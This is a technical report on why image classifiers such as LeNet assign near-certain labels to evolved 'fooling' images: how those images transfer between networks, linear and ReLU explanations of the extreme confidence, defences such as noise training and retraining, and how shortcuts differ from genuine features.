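If LeNet learned the patterns from handwriting, another LeNet trained on the same digits should have learned something similar. Nguyen and colleagues took two LeNets with different random starting weights, evolved 300 CPPN images on each, and showed them to the other. They did the same with two ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images from each. The percentages below are averages over the two directions.

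| Measure | Two LeNets (digits) | Two ImageNet networks (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top label from both networks | 46.0% | 64.4% |
| Same top label, and at least 99% confidence from both | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Matching images that scored higher on the original network | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 10% | 0.1% |

For the LeNets, 130 of 300 images matched in one direction (43.3%) and 146 of 300 in the other (48.7%). Chance would give about 30, even if the second network tends to give strange inputs the same label. Suppose the 300 images include 30 for each digit, as they would if they came from 30 complete runs. A network that called every image an 8 would match on only 30. To do better, it has to respond to something in the images that is related to the digit they were evolved for.

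An agreement of 46% would mean that about 40% of the images carried over for reasons other than chance, if the second network labelled the remaining 60% at random and so matched a tenth of them. This is only a rough estimate.

When the second LeNet gave an image the same label as the first, it was usually very confident too. In each direction, both networks gave 82 of the 300 images (27.3%) the same label with at least 99% confidence, which is about 59% of the matches. The results table and its caption give this 99% threshold, but the text of the supplement says that many matching images scored at least 99.99% on both networks. The difference is considerable because the higher threshold requires a much larger lead in the logits. Since the 27.3% figure comes from the table, it is safer to read it with the table's threshold.

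More than nine in ten of the matching images scored higher on the network they had evolved on. This would happen even if the two networks had learned almost the same features. The search selects images by their score on one network, so it also keeps small details that happen to raise the score on that network but not on another. The higher scores show that the search fits its images to the original network, but they give little evidence about whether the main pattern in an image is genuine.

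The images that did not transfer are harder to reconcile with the claim about learned features. On average, the second LeNet gave 54% of the digit images a different label, and Nguyen and colleagues describe these images as finely tuned to the original network. If nearly all of them also contain their digit's usual pattern, the pattern is not enough for a LeNet to assign the label. If most of them lack it, the pattern may be a good guide to which images transfer. Comparing transfer rates for images with and without the pattern would distinguish these possibilities, but the published results do not include this comparison.

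The digits that transferred best were 9, 6 and 2. The images for each of these converged on a similar design in independent runs, and the designs scored at least 99% on both networks. The low bar in the images for 2 therefore has more support than the vertical bar in the images for 1, which was not in the top three. If both LeNets tended to label strange images as 9, the images evolved for 9 would transfer well for that reason alone. Such a bias could distort the ranking, though it could not produce the overall agreement. Checking for it would require knowing how often each network labelled images evolved for other digits as 9.

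### What the two networks could share

The two LeNets had the same training data and architecture, and their fooling images came from the same kind of search. Each of these similarities could have contributed to the agreement.

The search alone cannot have produced the agreement between the networks. CPPNs will supply plenty of bars, but the second network must still connect a particular kind of bar with a particular digit. The search can inflate the agreement, though, because if most of the images are variations on a few simple shapes, agreement on those shapes will produce many matches. The 276 matching images are not 276 independent pieces of evidence that the networks learned the same things. The test also used only CPPN images, so it doesn't measure how often directly encoded static carries over from one LeNet to another.

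The architecture also cannot have produced the agreement without training. Before training, only random weights distinguish the output for 1 from the output for 7, so nothing would lead two networks with different random weights to link the same output with the same shape. The connection between labels and patterns must come from the training data. But the architecture influences how a trained network generalizes to images unlike its training data, and two networks with the same architecture may generalize in similar ways.

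For networks trained on photographs, changing the architecture reduced the agreement but did not eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues exchanged images between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network trained on the same photographs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of GoogLeNet's images, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of AlexNet's. Both figures are less than a third of the rate for two networks of the same design, but around 200 times the rate expected by chance.

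Researchers also evolved images to maximize the average confidence of three networks with different architectures. After 4,000 generations, the images for 231 of the 1,000 classes averaged at least 90%. Each network must therefore have given these images at least 70%, so some patterns work on several architectures at once. All three networks were convolutional, however, and the researchers did not run an equivalent test on digits.

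Changing the training data would be another way to narrow down the cause, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they studied adversarial perturbations on MNIST. They split the training set into two non-overlapping halves of 30,000 digits and found that a relatively large fraction of the altered digits that fooled a network trained on one half also fooled networks trained on the other. The weakness therefore could not have come from memorising particular images. However, both halves contain the same kind of handwriting, scaled and centred in the same way, so the result does not separate general properties of digits from peculiarities of MNIST. They also counted any wrong label as a success, whereas the fooling-image test requires both networks to choose the same wrong label.

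Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for such agreement that does not require the networks to recognize strokes. They suggested that separately trained networks make the same mistakes because they all resemble the linear classifier that the training data would produce. A linear classifier scores each digit by multiplying every pixel by a fixed weight and adding up the results, so it has one template per digit. If two LeNets behave roughly like this, they will apply the same templates to images that look nothing like handwriting, and could confidently agree about a pattern that plays no part in how they read real digits.

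Results from Szegedy and colleagues partly support this idea. They made perturbations to fool linear classifiers trained on MNIST, then applied them to two networks with hidden layers. Perturbations from a weakly regularised linear classifier caused errors on only 2.0% and 3.9% of the digits. Those from a strongly regularised one, whose training heavily penalised large weights, caused errors on 48.1% and 47.0%. The perturbations from the strongly regularised classifier were more than twice as large (0.14 per pixel on average, against 0.06), but size cannot be the whole explanation, since random noise of 0.3 caused errors on about 5%. A simple linear template can therefore capture something that more complex digit networks share. The networks tested had no convolutional layers, and the altered images began as real digits, so it is uncertain how much of LeNet's response to evolved bars works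 this way.

Some of the agreement might also come from features that both networks use on real images. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded each hidden unit's responses to a large set of real photographs, then paired it with the unit in another network whose responses were most closely correlated with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had some that no single unit in the others represented.

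This would fit the mixed results for fooling images. An image would transfer if the search exploited features common to many networks, but not if it exploited features peculiar to one. But neither study traced a fooling image to the units responsible, and the balance of common and peculiar features may differ between a LeNet trained on ten digits and a network trained on 1,000 classes of photographs.

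### Transfer without a visible pattern

An image can also transfer when people see no pattern in it. Kumano and colleagues tested whether networks respond only to the recognisable fragments in earlier fooling images, such as the baseball's stitches. They took images of a single shade and used an evolutionary search to choose the positions and values of a few altered pixels. On MNIST, five pixels were enough. For a convolutional network with max pooling, the kind of pooling in Caffe's LeNet, the best of ten attempts reached 99% or 100% for every digit on black and grey backgrounds. On a white background, the method failed for 7 and reached 85% for 9, but worked for the other eight digits.

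They blamed max pooling, which discards information about position, so the network can detect small features without detecting how they connect. A version without max pooling still reached 100% for every digit on black, but mostly scored 0% on grey and white. Five pixels can hardly form a bar like those in the CPPN images, so high confidence doesn't require a visible class pattern. SPOOF's scattered dots on LeNet are further evidence of this.

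To test transfer, Kumano and colleagues used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took the five-pixel images that scored at least 90% on one network and counted how many also scored at least 90% on another. The share ranged from 9% to 45%, depending on the pair of networks. This test was in one respect harder than the exchange between two LeNets, because the three networks had different architectures.

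The altered pixels may not fully explain why images transferred between networks. Two of the networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, each classified a plain grey image as a ship with 81% confidence before anyone changed a pixel. Some images could have transferred because the networks already agreed about the background, but the published totals are not broken down by background colour. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the altered pixels form features that several networks learn but people cannot recognise.

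If they are right, the exchange between the LeNets is good evidence that the networks have learned something in common, but weaker evidence that it is the bars. An evolved image for 2 contains a low bar that people can see, along with grey levels and edges that they may overlook, and the second network received all of these together. The most direct way to separate them would be to show both LeNets a plain low bar drawn by hand. If both classified it as a 2 with high confidence, the bar alone would be sufficient. If they didn't, the visible pattern would be at most part of the reason the evolved images work.

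## Why is the network nearly certain?

LeNet gives 99% confidence or more not only to images with clean bars but also to static, scattered dots and images with five altered pixels, so its certainty needs an explanation that doesn't depend on a visible pattern. The reason the output is 99.99% rather than 40% may apply to almost any image, including images with no digit-like features. Why the images for 1 contain upright bars is a separate question, and its answer depends on the handwriting and on the search.

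### Regions larger than their examples

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the certainty to LeNet being a discriminative model, which learns only $p(y \mid x)$. Such a model divides the whole space of possible images among the classes, but training shapes the borders mainly where real examples of different classes are close together. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region for 1 while being far from any handwritten 1.

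*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) illustrates this with a one-dimensional example. A classifier is trained to tell apples from watermelons by weight, on two apples (0.2 and 0.25 kg) and two watermelons (5.25 and 7.3 kg). It puts the border at 2.75 kg, halfway between the heaviest apple and the lightest watermelon. It therefore classifies a 50 kg fruit as a watermelon, though no such fruit may exist.

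Suppose the log-odds for watermelon rise by 2 for every kilogram above the border (an invented figure). The 5.25 kg watermelon then has log-odds of 5, or 99.3% confidence. The 50 kg fruit has log-odds of 94.5, which rounds to 100% on any ordinary display. The model is more confident about the impossible fruit than about either of the watermelons it learned from, because its confidence depends on distance from the border, not on distance from the examples.

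If oversized regions cause the certainty, shrinking them should make a network harder to fool. Kardan and Stanley tried this on MNIST by giving each digit several output units instead of one. During training, the units for the correct digit must share the probability equally. At test time, the network multiplies their outputs, so a digit scores highly only if its units have similar outputs. With two units per digit, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a rescaled score of $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.36. The units start from different random weights, and training forces their outputs to match only near real examples.

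The new network classified digits as accurately as an ordinary one (99.18% against 99.14%). Kardan and Stanley made 200 attempts to fool each network, 20 per digit, by training a small generator to produce images that scored above 99%. They fooled the ordinary network every time, after fewer than 13 updates of the generator on average. They fooled the new one in 47% of attempts, after more than 5,000 updates on average. For the digit 1, all 20 attempts failed. This is good evidence that the size of the regions matters. However, multiplication also makes 99% a stricter threshold, and accuracy doesn't measure how many real digits still score above it.

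### Would a model of the images notice?

A generative model learns the joint probability of image and label, which includes the term that LeNet lacks:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x).$$

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model might be harder to fool, because it could assign a low $p(x)$ to a strange image and the user could then discount the model's confidence in its label. In the fruit example, $p(x)$ would be close to zero at 50 kg. They could not test the idea on photographs, because the generative models of the time did not work well on such large images.

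Later models did estimate $p(x)$, but the results were discouraging. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained one on FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. New pictures of clothing averaged 2.958 bits per pixel and handwritten digits averaged 1.833, where a lower number means a likelier image. The model therefore rated digits as much likelier than clothes, even though its training data contained no digits. A model trained on MNIST, however, gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits.

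Their tests of artificial images are more relevant to the evolved ones. A model trained on clothing scored random noise at 8.686 bits per pixel, far worse than any real image, and a completely black image at 0.339, far better. A check on $p(x)$ would therefore probably catch directly encoded static, but it might well miss a smooth CPPN image with a bar or two on a plain background, which is closer to the black image than to the noise. Nobody seems to have run this check on the evolved digits.

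Better models would not necessarily solve the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that such misleading likelihoods can arise even when the model estimates the density perfectly. For example, suppose each of the 784 pixels is independently black with probability 80% and white otherwise. The most likely image is entirely black, because each pixel is more likely to be black than white. But its probability is $0.8^{784}$, or about $10^{-76}$, and practically every image the process produces has around 157 white pixels. To detect a strange image, a system would have to check whether the image's likelihood is typical, as well as whether it is high.

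Being generative is not enough to protect a classifier against altered digits either. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbations caused a 97.5% error rate in a generative model of MNIST.

### Eighty small contributions

The large regions explain how an image can be far from the data and still belong to a class. They do not explain why confidence there should be so extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation based on simple addition, and it is easiest to follow in a classifier that is completely linear. Its lead for the digit 2 over another digit $j$ is

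$$z_2 - z_j = b + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is how much that pixel favours 2 over $j$, and $b$ is a constant. No single pixel needs to matter much, because there are 784 of them.

Take a black image for which all ten digits tie, and suppose that 80 of its pixels would each add 0.15 to the lead of 2 over every other digit. (The figures are invented, and a real pixel would favour 2 over some digits more than others.) Lighting one of them raises the confidence from 10% to 11.4%. Lighting 20 gives a lead of 3 and a confidence of 69%, and lighting 40 gives 97.8%. With all 80 lit, the lead is $80 \times 0.15 = 12$, so

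$$p_2 = \frac{e^{12}}{e^{12} + 9} \approx 0.9999.$$

The 80 pixels make up about a tenth of the image, and the sum doesn't depend on whether they touch each other or form a stroke. The image therefore need not contain a 2, or any part of a 2 that a person could point to.

Pixels chosen at random would mostly cancel out. If each were equally likely to add or subtract 0.15, the total for 80 of them would typically be within about 1.3 of zero. Selecting helpful pixels is easy in a linear model, because a pixel that helps on its own also helps in combination with others. A search can therefore add them one at a time without getting stuck. This would explain why a method as crude as SPOOF works on LeNet.

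The same sum separates the two questions at the start of this section. The handwriting a classifier learned from determines which pixels have positive weights for each digit. If those for 2 are concentrated near the base, a low horizontal bar lights many of them at once, and a CPPN can draw that bar with a single node. A search that mutates pixels separately will light the same pixels as scattered dots. The network would then be certain about both images for the same reason, even though they look different.

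Goodfellow and colleagues tested the account on 10,000 images of pure noise, in which every pixel was an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever an MNIST classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
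| Softmax regression (purely linear) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear sums, whereas RBF units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The linear classifier has no hidden layers and still fails on most of the noise, so the problem does not require depth. The RBF result shows that confidence far from the data is a property of particular kinds of classifier. However, RBF units handle variation in handwriting poorly. In a related test, a shallow RBF network averaged only 60.6% confidence on ordinary MNIST digits.

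This noise is a harsh test because about two thirds of its pixel values lie outside the range from black to white. It can't be displayed as an image, and the larger values produce larger sums. The favoured digit also varied in a way that has little to do with handwriting. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5 and none as 8, whereas Kardan and Stanley's ordinary network labelled uniform random noise as 8 more than 60% of the time.

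LeNet is not linear, so the sum can only approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues give two reasons to think that networks of this general kind are close to linear. When they changed the pixels of an image of a 4 steadily in one direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network, the curves had long straight stretches with a few bends. They also gave the linear classifier perturbed digits that had fooled the maxout network. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases.

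*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. It describes two artificial classes of images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Pushing an image of one class along the classifier's weights produces a genuine member of the other class, so no adversarial examples exist. The objection concerns perturbed images, but it also limits what the linear account can explain about fooling images. Addition accounts for the size of the lead, but not for why the best-scoring images for a 2 fail to look like a 2, which must depend on the weights the classifier has learned.

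### Far from the data

Some networks, such as the Caffe version of LeNet, are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if you multiply almost any input to such a network by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

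The proof starts from the fact that such a network is linear in pieces. For any given input, each rectified linear unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the whole network is one linear function. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and in region $r$ the logits are

$$z(x) = V_r x + a_r,$$

with one row of the matrix $V_r$ and one entry of $a_r$ for each class. Convolution and max pooling preserve this structure.

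Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line from the black image. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. As there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, if $v_k$ is the row for class $k$, the lead of $k$ over class $j$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

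As $\alpha$ grows, the first term grows in proportion and the second stays fixed. The class $k$ with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ therefore leads every other class by a margin that grows without limit, and its softmax confidence approaches 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie exactly for the largest value, which happens for almost no $x$ unless two rows of $V_r$ are identical. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

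*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem is specifically about ReLU networks and that people often overstate its scope. The theorem also requires scaling inputs up without limit, but pixels cannot be brighter than white. Most MNIST digits already contain white pixels, so multiplying a digit's pixel values by even 1.1 takes it outside the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

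They therefore measured the smallest multiplier that, in practice, brought a LeNet-type network to 99.9% confidence on uniform random noise. The median over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for MNIST, compared with 8.1 for the photographs of CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in colour. They also clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, so that every pixel that had gone past white became white. On MNIST, 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. A digit classifier can thus be nearly certain about random noise within the valid pixel range, even though the theorem does not guarantee it.

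The linear pieces also let us ask more precisely whether the response to an evolved bar is an off-data response. Inside any one region, the network behaves like a linear classifier with fixed templates. If an evolved image lies in the same region as some real 1s, or in one with nearly the same $V_r$, the weights that produce its score also score handwriting. If it lies in a region that no digit ever enters, training may never have tested its templates, but the network can be extremely confident in either case.

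### Teaching a network to be unsure

Ordinary digit networks are often nearly certain about images unlike their training data, but training can remove some of this certainty. Hein and colleagues filled half of every training batch with smoothed noise and penalised the network for giving any digit a high probability on those images. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then applied the penalty to the altered image. The table gives the average confidence in the top digit.

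| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| Greyscale photographs | 49.2% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The ordinary network's confidence averaged only 46.3% on unselected noise, but limited changes to the same noise raised the average to 100%. Both kinds of noise training brought these averages close to 10%, an even split across the ten digits, while the error rate on real digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.74% or 0.66%, depending on the kind of training.

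Noise training hardly changed the network's confidence on handwritten letters. Letters consist of pen strokes, and some, such as o and i, can look exactly like digits, so a network that has to recognise strokes in digits will also respond to them in letters. CPPN images with bars resemble letters more than noise. Noise training might therefore eliminate the evolved static but leave many of the bars, which would suggest that the network is confident about the two kinds of fooling image for different reasons. Hein and colleagues did not test evolved images.

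### Training on the fooling images themselves

Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST and filled it with CPPN fooling images. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the median confidence for each of the fourteen retrained networks, and twelve had medians above 97%. The exceptions were the fourth network in the series, at 72.52%, and the seventh, at 76.13%. In both cases, the next network's median was back above 97%, even though it had trained on more fooling images.

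The effect of retraining is easier to see in odds than in percentages this close to 100. The original network's 99.99% means odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the digit, the last network's 99.15% means about 117 to 1, and 72.52% means less than 3 to 1. By the final round, retraining had weakened the evidence that the search could assemble, but not steadily, since the twelfth network was at 99.97%, or more than 3,000 to 1. Each round had only one network, so the two low values may reflect chance differences in training rather than progress that the next round undid.

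The same treatment worked much better on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 CPPN images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and trained a network for about ten days. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% in a single round. Without that many fooling images, retraining did not prevent fooling. Over-representing them made no difference on MNIST.

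Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. This is plausible, since few photographs consist of smooth, regular shapes, whereas an MNIST digit is a few simple strokes on a plain background. A photograph classifier can therefore reject nearly everything CPPNs produce without rejecting real photographs, but a digit classifier that rejected every clean upright bar would start to reject real 1s. If this explains the failure on MNIST, it is mild evidence that the evolved images share something with real digits. The failure would also fit a digit space so full of fooling images that 20,000 examples rule out few of them.

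Gupta and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2025 with three networks and three searches. They added 10,000 training images as the extra class but retrained only the last layer. The first row below shows the 2015 result, and all figures are median confidences.

| Network | Search | Layers retrained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2015) | CPPN | All | 88.1% | 11.7% |
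| AlexNet | CPPN | Last | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct | Last | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | Last | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | Last | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | Last | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | Last | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | Last | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | Last | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | Last | 99.61% | 99.99% |

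After retraining, the success rate fell sharply only for direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the search still fooled the network for 35.4% of the classes. SPOOF had 150,000 queries per class after retraining, up from 50,000, so its higher scores do not mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute, and those layers were trained only on photographs. If none of their features distinguishes CPPN images, retraining the last layer can do little to help the network recognize them. The two AlexNet rows for CPPN images used the same kind of search and a similar number of fooling images, yet one fell by 76 points and the other by 7. Retraining all the layers is the most likely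 reason for the gap. Gupta and colleagues did not retrain a digit network, so the fifteen networks of 2015 are still the closest evidence on whether this remedy works for LeNet.

### What a confidence score says about a feature

When LeNet confidently labels an MNIST test digit as a 2, the digit very probably has the strokes of a 2. The same confidence is much weaker evidence about the strokes in an evolved image, because the search kept that image for its high confidence score.

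A score of 99.99% does not show what produced the winning digit's lead, because the lead is a sum. A lead of 12 could come from 80 faint contributions, one strong response to a bar, or marks that count heavily against the other nine digits.

Even removing the bar and watching the confidence can mislead, because a bar that contributes the same amount to two images can look irrelevant in one and decisive in the other. Suppose that a bar adds 4 to the digit 1's lead over every other digit. If the total lead is 12, erasing the bar reduces it to 8 and lowers the confidence from 99.99% to 99.7%. If the total lead is 5, erasing the bar reduces it to 1 and lowers the confidence from 94% to 23%.

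Low confidence is just as ambiguous. An image may contain a bar that strongly favours a 1 and still receive a low confidence score for that digit, because a second stroke favours a 7 equally strongly.

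## What makes a pattern a genuine feature or a shortcut?

We can't tell from LeNet's confidence what produced it, so we need other evidence to judge whether the evolved bars are genuine features. Which evidence counts depends on what the terms mean. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that even "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so earlier experiments on simplicity bias used artificially combined images, in which the experimenters knew which pixels held which feature. For this report, it is enough to define a feature broadly as any property that a computer could measure in an image, such as a flat base, the total amount of ink or the brightness of one pixel.

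### Rules that pass the usual test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They sort the rules a network could learn by how widely each one works. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind. A shortcut works on new images of the same kind but fails on images that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on those images too.

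One example is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Test images with the original arrangement cannot show which rule the network uses, because location, shape and pixel count all give the right answers.

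Digit classifiers can use similar shortcuts. A 1 usually takes less ink than any other digit, so low total brightness is good evidence for a 1 in MNIST. It would be much worse evidence if people wrote with thick felt-tip pens.

MNIST's test set is poorly suited to exposing such rules. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note that the original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that MNIST's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discards information about which patterns hold from one group of writers to another. If census workers usually gave a 2 a flat base and students usually gave it a loop, training a network on the workers' digits and testing it on the students' would show how much it depended on the base. After shuffling, both sets would contain both kinds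 of 2. LeNet's low error rate on that test set therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues treat fooling images as a sign of shortcut learning. Their example is an abstract pattern that networks confidently label as a guitar, perhaps because they have learned to detect strings or a curved outline instead of guitars. But they also say that a good test on changed data needs a well-defined intended answer, which white noise lacks. An evolved image has the same problem, because none of the ten digits is the right label for it. Such an image can suggest what a network responds to, but to show that the response is a shortcut, researchers need changed images that still have correct labels.

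### Artefacts

Some patterns are not errors, even though a classifier's designers did not intend it to learn them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that debates about networks have relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. He adds a third category, the artefact. An artefact arises when a method of recording or processing interacts with something real. A lens flare in a photograph is an example. It helps show where the light source is, but the scene contained no bright streak, and much of the flare's appearance depends on the lens.

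Another of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If you approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. You can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but it distorts the height of the signal there, so whether it is a nuisance depends on whether you want to know the location or the height.

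Centring the MNIST digits by their centre of mass could create artefacts of this kind. A 7 has much of its ink near the top, so centring moves it down and leaves a wider blank strip above it. A 6 is heavier at the bottom and moves up. The width of the strip therefore carries some information about the digit, although the writers didn't put it there. A network that used this artefact would be relying on a shortcut, because it would do well on MNIST but worse on digits centred by their outlines.

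Buckner wrote mainly about perturbed images. His artefacts help to predict the class of real images, but a network's response to images unlike its training data need not. The two ideas overlap only where the processing behind that response also affects how the network handles real digits.

Buckner proposes several ways to identify artefacts. One is to find out which design choices produce which patterns, as researchers did for the checkerboard textures that some image generators leave in their pictures. Another is triangulation, or applying methods that differ as much as possible and trusting what they agree on. Exchanging images between two LeNets was a weak test by this standard, because the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Buckner also suggests changing the pattern to see whether anything else changes. For example, removing the upright stroke of a 1 leaves hardly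 any digit, while a 7 with a wider strip above it is still a 7.

### Five criteria that come apart

Discussions of fooling images often run together five different claims about a pattern:

1. It predicts the class in the data.
2. The network uses it on real inputs.
3. It belongs to what the class is.
4. It keeps predicting the class when conditions change.
5. People can recognise it.

A discriminative feature only has to predict the class in the data. A shortcut does this too, but stops working when conditions change. A genuine feature must also belong to the class and keep predicting it when conditions change. A partial feature belongs to the class but is only a piece of it, and an off-data response plays no role on real inputs. None of these definitions depends on whether people can recognise the pattern, although researchers often check that first.

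A vertical bar is only moderately good evidence for a 1, because many 4s, 7s and 9s contain one, but a vertical bar with blank space around it is excellent evidence. The blank space therefore helps predict a 1. It is also part of what makes a digit a 1, since adding a horizontal stroke at the top turns it into a 7.

People do not recognise the evolved images for 1, despite their bars. If the bar drives the score, LeNet may require too little, responding to the right stroke but giving too little weight to marks that would lead a person to reject the image. The bar would then be a genuine but partial feature that LeNet accepts as sufficient.

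Whether LeNet uses the bar on real 1s is a separate question that only tests on real digits can answer. A feature can predict a class well without affecting a network's output, as the paired-picture experiments below show. A feature can also belong to a class without helping to distinguish that class from others, like the rounded top that 2s and 3s share.

The bar should keep predicting a 1 when the pen or writer changes, but not under every change. Some people write a 1 with a strong slant or a long upstroke, and turning the page by 90 degrees produces a dash. Even when everyone would accept a feature as part of a digit, how strongly it predicts the digit can vary. In the earlier invented example, a flat base multiplied the odds of a 2 over a 3 by 40. If 2s and 3s are equally common, an image with a flat base is a 2 with probability 40/41, or 97.6%. If 3s are nine times as common, the probability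 is 40/49, or 81.6%, even though people write both digits the same way as before. "Keeps predicting" should therefore mean that the feature still favours the class, not that the probability stays the same.

People would probably read a clean bar as a 1, or as a lower-case l if they expected letters. For most patterns, what people recognize matches what predicts the label less closely. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better equipment. The traces would predict the label, but viewers could not see them. People may also see partial features clearly without finding them sufficient to identify the class. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that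 the visible features in fooling images made from photograph classes often only narrowed the options for people, while the network picked one class out of a thousand.

### A low bar and a corner pixel

The low horizontal bar for 2 is a weaker candidate for a genuine feature than the upright bar for 1. It is part of one common way of writing the digit, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a 2 with a looped base is still a 2, and a flat base without the curve above it is only a line. The bar would predict the class less well among writers who prefer loops, and much less well if the images also included letters such as E, L and Z.

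LeNet probably does not depend on the flat base alone. MNIST's test set contains about 1,000 2s, and the 2015 network made only 94 errors across all ten digits, so it read at least nine in ten of the 2s correctly. Unless nearly all of those 2s have flat bases, the network must have other ways to recognise the digit. A flat base could still add a lot to the score when it is present.

Geirhos and colleagues would count the use of some partial features as shortcut learning. In their account, a network that identifies cats by the texture of their fur uses an important attribute of cats as if it were the whole definition. A separate term, "partial feature", is still useful because it distinguishes attributes of the object itself, such as a cat's fur, from things that often appear with it, such as the grass around a cow.

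A single corner pixel has nothing to do with any digit, but its role depends on the training data. In MNIST the corners are blank. Take a linear classifier with softmax outputs, in which $w_{ki}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to digit $k$. After each training image, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w_{ki} = -\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If $x_i$ is zero in every image, the weight never moves from its random starting value. Lighting the pixel later will still change the scores, by amounts that have nothing to do with handwriting. This is an off-data response in its purest form. (In LeNet, a lit corner would set off filters trained on strokes elsewhere in the image.)

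Now suppose someone lights the corner pixel in every training image of a 2 and in no other image. The pixel now predicts the class perfectly, so its weight for 2 will grow and the pixel will become a shortcut.

| Criterion | Upright bar for 1 | Low bar for 2 | Corner pixel added to every 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the class in the data | Very well if the rest is blank | Probably well | Perfectly |
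| Used on real inputs | Needs testing | Not alone, but perhaps partly | Very likely |
| Belongs to the class | Yes, it is most of a 1 | Yes, in one common form of a 2 | No |
| Survives changed conditions | New pens and most writers | Not writers who use loops | No |
| Recognisable to people | Usually, when clean | As a line, not as a 2 | No |

### Digits with a planted shortcut

Researchers know that a feature is a shortcut when they plant it themselves, whereas with natural data they have to argue about it. Arjovsky and colleagues planted colour as a shortcut in a dataset called Coloured MNIST. They divided the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, then switched the label of a random quarter of the images, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time.

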